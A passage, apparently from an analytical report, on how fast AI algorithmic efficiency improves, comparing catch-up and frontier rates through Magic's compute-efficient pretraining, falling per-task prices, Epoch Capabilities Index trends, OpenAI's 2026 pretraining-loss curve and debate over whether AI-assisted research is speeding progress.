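A recent example from large models suggests the opposite. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026), the AI company Magic reports that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the strongest open-weight base models, with about 50 times less compute. Magic's run used 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $500,000. The company then trained a model with ten times as much compute, and its loss was clearly lower than that of any open-weight base model Magic tested.

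The comparison uses loss on text that Magic kept out of its training data, including private code and recent research papers. Magic fitted a scaling curve to its own runs to estimate how much compute its recipe needs to match each rival. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the saving was 48x on private code, 45x on research papers (21x on mathematics papers alone) and 127x on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The saving does not apply equally to all capabilities, because Magic chose its training data to suit programming and AI research and gave low priority to subjects such as local news and sport.

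Magic's compute saving also depends on the comparison model. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash came within 2% of V4 Pro's loss on private code with about a quarter of the compute. Against V4 Flash, Magic's saving on the same code was 29x. Some of the 50x saving therefore reflects the extra compute DeepSeek used for a small final improvement.

The 50x figure is the gap between two companies' recipes, not a yearly rate. Turning it into a catch-up rate would require knowing when a model first reached that loss and how much compute it used. The leading closed models may have reached it earlier, but outsiders can't test their base models. Magic attributes its gains to tens of separate changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. It doesn't publish the size of its models or how much data they were trained on, so for now the compute saving is available to Magic but not to followers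 in general.

The result is relevant to Scher's forecast because Magic's smaller run used slightly less compute than the 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP that Scher predicted for an index score of 65. However, the index tests finished models, and a base model that matches another on loss may do much worse after post-training. Magic gave its smaller model a short round of reinforcement learning, and it then solved 31% of a private set of competition mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, presumably after far more reinforcement learning. Magic's ten times larger model solved 72%.

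### Epoch AI's best guess

Epoch AI surveyed the published estimates, apart from the speedrun and Magic's later result, and settled on a best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Unlike the older 3x figure, this estimate is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Epoch AI treats it as a judgment that might change from one day to the next.

Some evidence supports lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources for 3x to 4x a year: a guess of about 4x by Anthropic head Dario Amodei, the 2024 estimate from pretraining loss, and a calculation from the prices that users pay. These are different quantities, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's own comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that took about the same compute to train, gives 2x to 5x on a test of general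 knowledge.

At 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3's training methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes in architecture and training algorithms alone could explain so much. Progress may also have been slower before post-training became important, in which case 10x describes recent years better than the whole period.

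Better data would narrow the range, but the most useful data are private. The leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so many of the models that first reached a capability can't be included in the estimates. Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to track a capability from the first model that has it to later models that match it with less compute. Information about post-training is even scarcer. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models seem to have improved as much as they would have with about ten times more training compute, but there is too little public data to estimate how quickly such gains accumulate.

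Even with more data, the estimates might not converge on a single rate. The rate differed across Scher's levels, across Magic's subject areas and between the two phases of the speedrun, and at least some of those differences are probably real. The compute needed for a particular dangerous capability could fall at a very different rate from 10x a year, even if 10x is a good average.

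## How fast the price of using a fixed capability falls

Once a developer rents out a model or releases it for download, other people only have to pay to run it. Some downloaded models can run on a single graphics card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer card are a year or less behind the frontier.

A developer pays for training once, but running costs arise every time someone uses the model. The arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, those the model uses for that token. Training compute is roughly proportional to that number multiplied by the amount of training data. A developer can therefore spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Suppose a model with half the parameters matches the original after training on four times as much data.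 Its training takes twice as much compute, but running it takes half as much arithmetic per token. The price of using the capability could therefore fall even though training took more compute.

### Prices per token

In March 2025, Epoch AI published estimates for six benchmarks: one each for science questions, general knowledge and coding, two for mathematics problems, and Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. It used the direct method from the previous section, with price per token in place of training compute.

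The price of using a fixed capability fell 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond at $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted line falls 40x a year for this capability. The first and last prices alone give about 27x, because the line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

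Prices fell most slowly for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level of general knowledge and coding. They fell fastest for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, from $7.50 to $0.12, a trend based on four models released over seven months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. When it removed the data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year.

Prices may have started falling faster in 2024, but the 21 trends that Epoch AI lists are not independent evidence of it, because nine of them end with the same model, Phi 4. If training aimed at benchmarks inflated Phi 4's scores, all nine trends are too steep. Epoch AI notes that such training seems to have become more common since 2024.

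### The cost of a completed task

Someone who wants a piece of work done pays for all the tokens it takes:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

Input and output tokens have different prices, so in practice this is a sum over token types. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study because they use so many tokens.

Token prices can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for both version 1.2 and version 1.3 of its Muse Spark model. But Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that the average cost of a task in its Intelligence Index rose from $0.40 with version 1.2 to $0.55 with version 1.3. The main reason was that the new version used about 57% more input tokens on tests of multi-step work with tools.

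Suppose Meta had also cut all its token prices by 20%. A chart of token prices would show a 20% fall, but the average task would cost $0.44, 10% more than before. Meta would have had to cut prices by 27% to keep the cost at $0.40. Customers did get a better model for the extra money, since version 1.3 scored four points higher. A fair measurement therefore has to count the tokens used per task and hold the score fixed.

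Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, did both. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices that any host offered at the time, which they took from archived web pages. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include 93 models for GPQA Diamond. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

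Here *price* is the cost of running the whole benchmark and *t* is time in years. The logit of a score is the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which accounts for points being harder to gain near 100%. The constant *c* gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. For GPQA Diamond, *c* is about −1.67, so the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

This estimate uses only the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The same method gives 11.7x a year for competition mathematics and 4.7x for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The software estimate has only 13 data points and a 90% interval of 0.7x to 32x, so that price may not have fallen.

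Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are much lower than Epoch AI's: they counted the tokens used, they started later, and they had many more models per benchmark. Counting tokens probably explains the least. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of the whole evaluation and found similar declines. The largest difference was between 200x a year for the evaluation cost and 400x for the token price.

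Two coding benchmarks also suggest that the cost of a fixed capability falls faster than 5x or 10x a year even when it includes every token the models use. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025. That is about 65x a year, or 33x to 146x depending on how one fits the line. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023, and the later Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for $0.0014 per task. On Aider Polyglot, which has 225 programming exercises in six languages, the cost halved every one to two and a half months, based on about a year of data.

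The WeirdML figures apply 2025 prices to older models. This matters little for closed models, whose prices rarely change after release, but some open models probably cost more when they came out.

The gap more likely comes from the choice of starting point. Epoch AI's trends and the WeirdML series both begin with the first model to reach a score, which is often very expensive for what it does. Much of the price drop comes soon afterwards, when somebody offers a model with the same score at an ordinary price. The equation in *The Price of Progress* instead averages over all score levels, including old ones where most of the drop may already have happened. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA Diamond results into score bands, the price fell 31x a year in the highest band and only 1.7x in the lowest. The rate for a newly reached capability may therefore be several times the average.

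### Cost per task in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a cost per task in June, which is the total cost of running a model through the Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks. The table lists models that scored 50 or 51 on the index that summer. Output token counts are totals for the whole index.

| Model | Released | Score | Output tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
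| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | before June | 51 | 109 million | $0.89 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z AI) | mid-June | 51 | 141 million | $0.32 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 8–10 July | 51 | 94 million | $0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 8–10 July | 51 | 125 million | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | end of July | 50 | – | about $0.03 |

The token counts come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and most of the costs from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The cost for GPT-5.4 comes from The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*, which gives a slightly higher cost for GLM-5.2 ($0.37). Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, reproduces the chart with DeepSeek's result and suggests the model may be the best value available.

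The cost fell about 11-fold in roughly six weeks from GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek's model, which scored one point lower. However, DeepSeek was already much cheaper than its rivals in June, when its V4 Pro model scored 44 at $0.04 a task and other leading models cost 20 to 45 times as much. Part of the sudden fall in the cost of scoring 50 therefore came from an unusually cheap seller reaching that level.

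Prices also fell near the top of the index. In July, Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 60 at $2.75 a task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.04. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 matched Fable 5 at 26% lower cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). By early September, Muse Spark 1.3 had matched GPT-5.6 Sol at $0.55 a task, a fifth of what Fable 5 had cost less than three months earlier.

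These intervals are too short to support a yearly rate, and the result also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* lists Muse Ember, a cheap model from November, with a score of 36 at $0.14 a task. The older Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 on its highest setting but costs $2.39 a task, 17 times as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, also an older model, scored 36 at about three times Muse Ember's cost. For a buyer who was already using Claude Haiku 5.5, the price fell to about a third.

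Muse Spark 1.3's score on that setting fell from 62 in September to 37 in November because Artificial Analysis revised the index in between. The costs changed too, because the new tasks take different amounts of work. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* avoids the problem by charting cost per task at fixed levels of a separate Progress Index, a combined capability score similar to the ECI.

### Separating the causes of a price fall

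Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out how much of the fall came from better algorithms. They first repeated their analysis with open-weight models only. Any company can host such a model, so a host that charges far above its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one. Prices should therefore follow costs more closely for open models than for closed ones, which only their developers or chosen partners can sell.

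Next, they adjusted for cheaper hardware. They assumed the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, so they divided the yearly fall in price by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The table shows the yearly fall after each step, with 90% intervals.

| Models and adjustment | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6x (2.2x to 9.6x) | 4.7x (1.9x to 11.3x) |
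| Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2x (1.5x to 6.8x) | 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x) |

The remaining decline is about 3x a year, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for 70% of the price decline on GPQA Diamond, hardware for 21%, and market competition for 9%. On competition mathematics, algorithmic progress accounts for only 48% and market competition for 37%.

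The hardware adjustment is the least controversial step. In the Epoch AI analysis behind it, performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which is slightly slower than a 30% annual fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead, to match that rate, would leave about 3.5x.

The competition step is weaker. The prices of closed models may have fallen faster because their developers made more technical progress. If so, the open-weight trend understates how much better algorithms contributed. However, among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, closed models suddenly became much cheaper while open ones did not, which is some evidence for competition.

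The result also depends on studying only the best-value models. With all open-weight models included, the price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2x a year, less than the hardware adjustment alone. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed, so the average model is a poor guide to the lowest cost. That is reasonable for estimating the lowest cost of a capability, but it means the 3x figure describes progress among the best-value models rather than across the industry.

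The similarity to the older estimate of 3x a year for training compute is probably a coincidence, since many methods that make a model cheaper to run don't reduce the compute needed to train it. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separates improvements that reduce the number of active parameters needed for a given quality from those that reduce the cost of running each parameter.

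A smaller model is more efficient to run, but the effect on training costs varies. A better architecture can reduce the compute needed for both training and running a model, whereas training a small model on much more data raises the training cost. Distillation can produce a cheap model, but someone must first train an expensive one. A *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can be cheap to run despite its large total size.

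The cost per parameter falls when hosts store intermediate results for reuse, represent the parameters with less precise numbers, or let a small model draft text that the large one checks. These savings are also real, but they apply mainly to running models. They help with training that generates a lot of text, such as reinforcement learning. That kind of training depends mostly on output tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices.

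Using fewer tokens to reach the same score is also a real efficiency gain. GPT-5.6 Luna, however, was cheaper than GPT-5.4 because of lower token prices. It cost less than a quarter as much per task despite producing 15% more output tokens. Muse Ember costs about 17 times less per task than Muse Spark 1.3. Its token price is about 11 times lower, and the remaining factor of about 1.5 must come from using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

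Cheaper hardware belongs in a forecast of what a capability will cost but not in an estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

When a seller lowers its price by cutting its margin, users benefit as much as they would from an efficiency gain, but efficiency hasn't improved. The seller can reverse such cuts, and they can't continue indefinitely because prices eventually approach costs. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused much of the decline where prices fell by 100x a year or more. Epoch AI considered this explanation and found no clear evidence for it. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without knowing the companies' costs, so the fastest price trends are poor evidence about algorithms and a risky basis for predicting future prices.

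### The rising cost of the best models

While fixed capabilities became cheaper, the best models became more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark and found it rose by 3x to 18x a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the new record-holder uses a hundred times as much computation, it costs ten times as much to run.

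Some of the improvement in scores therefore came from spending more on each answer. At the trend among the best-value models, a GPQA Diamond score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year. With the cost of running the benchmark held fixed, it would rise to about 66%, so roughly half of the progress (on the logit scale) was associated with higher spending. The effect was smaller for competition mathematics and software, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills without directly raising the cost of using the model.

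Among the record-holders, the GPQA Diamond trend was the same with and without the adjustment for cost. But there were only seven of them, and their costs rose along with their scores, so it is very hard to tell how much of their progress came from better methods.

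## How fast better methods raise the frontier

Progress at the frontier also has no single rate that anyone can observe directly. A new record-holding model often has both better methods and more compute than the last one. No developer has a reason to train a model with last year's methods and this year's compute, because it would be very expensive and already out of date.

Researchers therefore estimate the frontier rate by taking the growth rate of the best models' effective compute and subtracting the part that came from larger training runs.

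### The accounting identity

Because effective compute is the product of actual compute and efficiency, its yearly growth is also a product:

growth in effective compute = growth in actual compute × growth in efficiency

For the best models, the last term is the frontier rate, and any error in the other two terms carries over to it in full. In the earlier example, growth of 13.5x in effective compute and 4.5x in actual compute implied a frontier rate of 3x. If actual compute had grown only 2.25x, the frontier rate would be 6x.

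Most long-run estimates put compute growth at about 4x to 5x a year. Ho and colleagues reported in 2024 that compute grew a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, which is 4.6x a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives 4.5x since 2010, and a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI was 4x to 5x. Growth was faster in the early years. Hernandez and Brown cite an earlier OpenAI analysis that found a 300,000-fold increase from 2012 to 2018, or about 8x a year. These figures describe the industry's largest training runs over many years. One company's runs can grow much faster or slower in a particular year, and companies rarely disclose the compute behind their newest models.

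A company can do the calculation with its own data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. The company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then extends the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would need to match the 2026 model, say 10²⁶ FLOP. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3x. Davidson guesses that rumours of efficiency gains of 10x a year come from calculations like this.

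The gain depends on the size of the training run used to compare the methods. The company could instead train a model with its 2026 methods and only the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. The new methods contributed 3.3x to the real frontier model, but would have contributed 2.5x if compute had not grown. Davidson wants companies to publish the data for such comparisons.

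Outsiders can afford the experiment only with small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable and gives a total of 44x over six years, or about 1.9x a year.

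GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest of these models. Patel and Han suspect carefully selecting data helps small models more than large ones, because a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think saving compute was not the main contribution of better recipes. As models and computing clusters grew, training runs became unstable or ran out of memory, and much of the research went into preventing this. The accounting identity attributes the resulting growth to compute, although developers could not have used that compute without the research. A frontier rate calculated as a remainder therefore understates how much better methods improved the best models.

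### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Growth in effective compute has to be inferred from models' scores. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 points in June 2026.

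Converting points into effective compute requires knowing how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds. Epoch AI's scores for Meta's Llama models allow a rough estimate, since the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Llama 2-70B scores 15 points higher than Llama 2-7B, which took about a tenth of the compute. The same comparison gives about 12 points per tenfold increase for the original Llama models and about 8 for Llama 3.1. The table applies these three values to both trends. Its last column assumes that actual compute grew 4.5x a year.

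| Model family | ECI points per tenfold compute | Effective compute growth at 6 points a year | Effective compute growth at 14 points a year | Frontier rate at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 15 | 2.5x | 8.6x | 1.9x |
| Original Llama | 12 | 3.2x | 15x | 3.3x |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 5.6x | 56x | 12x |

The frontier rate since late 2024 could thus be from 2x to 12x, depending only on which model family is used. Ho and colleagues ran into the same problem with these families in their estimates. The scores are also imprecise (Epoch AI's 90% interval for Llama 2-7B runs from 89 to 105), and all these models are far below today's frontier.

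The results for 6 points a year look wrong for two of the families. For those two, they imply that effective compute grew more slowly than the 4.5x-a-year trend in actual compute, and so that methods got worse. More likely, the best non-reasoning models of 2023 and 2024 did not use 4.5x more compute each year. The long-run average is a poor guide to such a short period, and it may also be a poor guide to the years since.

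### Whether the frontier has sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested the apparent change of pace on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of results on WeirdML. For each metric, Epoch AI tried eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This penalises curves that fit the past well but predict badly.

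On three of the four metrics, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual metrics, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024 but doesn't show whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

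WeirdML showed no speed-up. The test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three metrics that did show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Dangerous skills that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

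In 2024, developers improved their training methods and also began to let models use much more computation on each answer. This extra computation is not part of training compute, so the accounting identity counts its effect as better methods.

The industry-wide trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. A late addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) splits the ECI by company and finds that only OpenAI sped up in 2024. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the industry as a whole has not doubled its pace twice.

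METR, which had access to confidential information, examined Anthropic's progress and estimated that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3x to 3x (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Epoch AI's public scores are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

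If ECI rises twice as fast, the yearly growth factor of effective compute is squared, because ECI points correspond to the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose effective compute had been growing 13.5x a year, with 4.5x from larger runs and 3x from better methods. Doubling the yearly gain in ECI points would raise that growth to 13.5², or about 182x. If actual compute still grew 4.5x a year, the frontier rate would have to be about 40x. If growth in actual compute had also risen to 4.5², or about 20x, a frontier rate of 9x would be enough.

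### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Much of an advance can come from better methods, as it did with GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large non-reasoning model, in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute, because OpenAI had focused on reinforcement learning instead of another larger pretraining run. GPT-5 still scored 150.0 on the ECI, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

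If actual compute did not grow, under the identity the entire gain of 12.4 points comes from better methods. That gain equals an efficiency improvement of about 7x if a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, and 35x if it adds 8. The two releases were just over five months apart.

These factors don't measure how fast the frontier rises, because GPT-4.5 was never the best model on the index. OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142.7 in December 2024. By June 2025, o3-pro had reached 147.5, so GPT-5 raised the record by only 2.5 points. GPT-5 can also reason at length before it answers, and users pay for that computation each time. The comparison is good evidence that a developer can surpass an older, larger model without a larger training run, but it can't show how much better methods add to the frontier in a year.

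### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss avoids some of these complications because it does not depend on reinforcement learning or on how long a model reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Pachocki considers pretraining the main source of a model's intelligence and wants developers to use loss in shared safety standards.

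The data cover 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. OpenAI tested them all on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted the data with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct token rose about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The fitted lines imply that loss fell by roughly 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with 0.07 in the three years before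 the break.

The exact ratio depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

The data may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the chart may hide some of the progress in 2024. That would make the early slope too flat but would not explain the steep fall two years later. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small.

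### Why a steady trend should flatten

Cotra and colleagues found the break surprising because standard scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly. A typical scaling law has the form

L = L₀ + a × E^(−α)

where *L* is the loss, *E* is effective compute, and *a* and *α* are constants. *L*₀ is the loss that remains however good the model is, because no one can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in *E* removes the same fraction of the loss above *L*₀.

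If each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the loss above *L*₀ by 10%, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, that loss would go from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73 over three years. The yearly improvements would be 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, shrinking even though effective compute grows at a steady rate.

If loss starts to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must be growing at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective pretraining compute had been growing 10x a year before the change, it would now have to grow 10⁷x, or ten million times, a year, which is not credible. If it had been growing only 1.5x a year, the new rate would be 1.5⁷x, or about 17x, a year, which is close to the usual estimates for the industry. A speedup this large is therefore much easier to explain if OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled before 2026.

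The curve describes the combined effect of compute and methods on pretraining at one company. Loss data alone can't show how much of the improvement came from each. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would at least show whether newer models have a lower loss than older ones trained with similar compute.

### AI researchers or a backlog

One explanation for the break is that AI systems now do enough of the research to speed up progress. The main evidence comes from METR's work on Anthropic rather than from OpenAI's curve. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. They calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74).

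Outsiders can't check this guess. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are also very uncertain about it.

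gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's break and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In the meantime, its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-6.2 five to six months later, although it did not release the model until November. Outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for OpenAI to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then use its spare compute in a few larger runs.

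gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the near-stall that the scaling law implies. Pachocki's own expectations also leave room for it. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027.

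If a backlog of research and chips is the main cause of the faster fall in OpenAI's loss, the fall should slow down again when the backlog runs out, perhaps during 2027. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fall should continue at the new pace or become steeper. Nine months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents as a response to Pachocki's article. According to METR's reading, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their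 values are not directly comparable.

If gw's explanation is right, we would expect a smaller break at Anthropic, which had not stalled. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any speed-up at Anthropic, so if that speed-up is real, something else must have contributed.

nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This could explain why Anthropic's ECI scores began to rise faster in late 2025, even if AI did not help with the research. It does not explain a faster fall in pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Larger training runs or better pretraining methods, whoever found them, could explain that fall.

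Google DeepMind's experience weakens the case that AI is speeding up progress in general. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

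About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though things may have changed within weeks. The remark was also partly about faster releases, and frequent releases can be mistaken for faster progress. Epoch AI interpolated between releases in one version of its April test for that reason.

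### Why the index shows no break in 2026

The best scores on capability indices have not risen faster since February 2026, though they arguably should have if OpenAI's base models have improved so much faster since then. The ECI record rose 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 six months later, or about 15 points a year, which is almost exactly the existing trend. Techkoll reports that METR's own capability index shows no break in trend either.

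In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason. A model's benchmark results depend on the quality of its base model and on how much it gains from using more output tokens to work longer on a problem. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a developer can raise its scores by improving either one. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between the two.

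Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 2 points in 2025 from a better base model and 12 from better use of output tokens. The next year it gains 10 points from the base model and 4 from token use. The index rises 14 points in both years, but the base model's contribution grows fivefold.

OpenAI's earlier models fit the first half of this account well. The table lists pairs of models with similar pretraining loss and gives Epoch AI's score for each model. The loss comparison for GPT-4o and o3 comes from Lorica, and the other two come from Mowshowitz.

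| Earlier model | Later model | ECI, earlier | ECI, later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3 (April 2025) | 128.8 | 147.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126.2 | 153.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 137.6 | 158.7 | 21.0 |

Lorica gives slightly different capability scores for the first pair, 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Techkoll similarly quotes Kaplan as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised scores on measures such as the ECI but barely changed loss. Anyone who tracked only loss between 2023 and 2025 would have missed most of the progress of OpenAI's models, which matters for proposals to limit training by loss.

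The second half of the account has less support. It requires gains from using output tokens to have slowed just as pretraining sped up, and the reported data don't show that directly. METR describes its notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports. Another possibility is that the ECI data are too early or too noisy. Fable 5 dates from June, and its score has a 90% interval of 159 to 166. GPT-6.2, which has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, came out only in November.

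### Whether the frontier rate is still the slower one

Measured in training compute, the frontier rate was probably slower than the catch-up rate between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's best guess for the catch-up rate is 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x. For the frontier rate, the middle row of the ECI conversion gives 3.3x a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5x from time horizons. But their interval was 1.9x to 37x, so the two rates could easily have been equal.

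The compute growth figure is also uncertain. If the best models' training compute grew only 2x a year after 2023, because OpenAI and perhaps others failed to scale up, the frontier rate in the middle row would be about 7x, and the gap between the two rates would nearly disappear.

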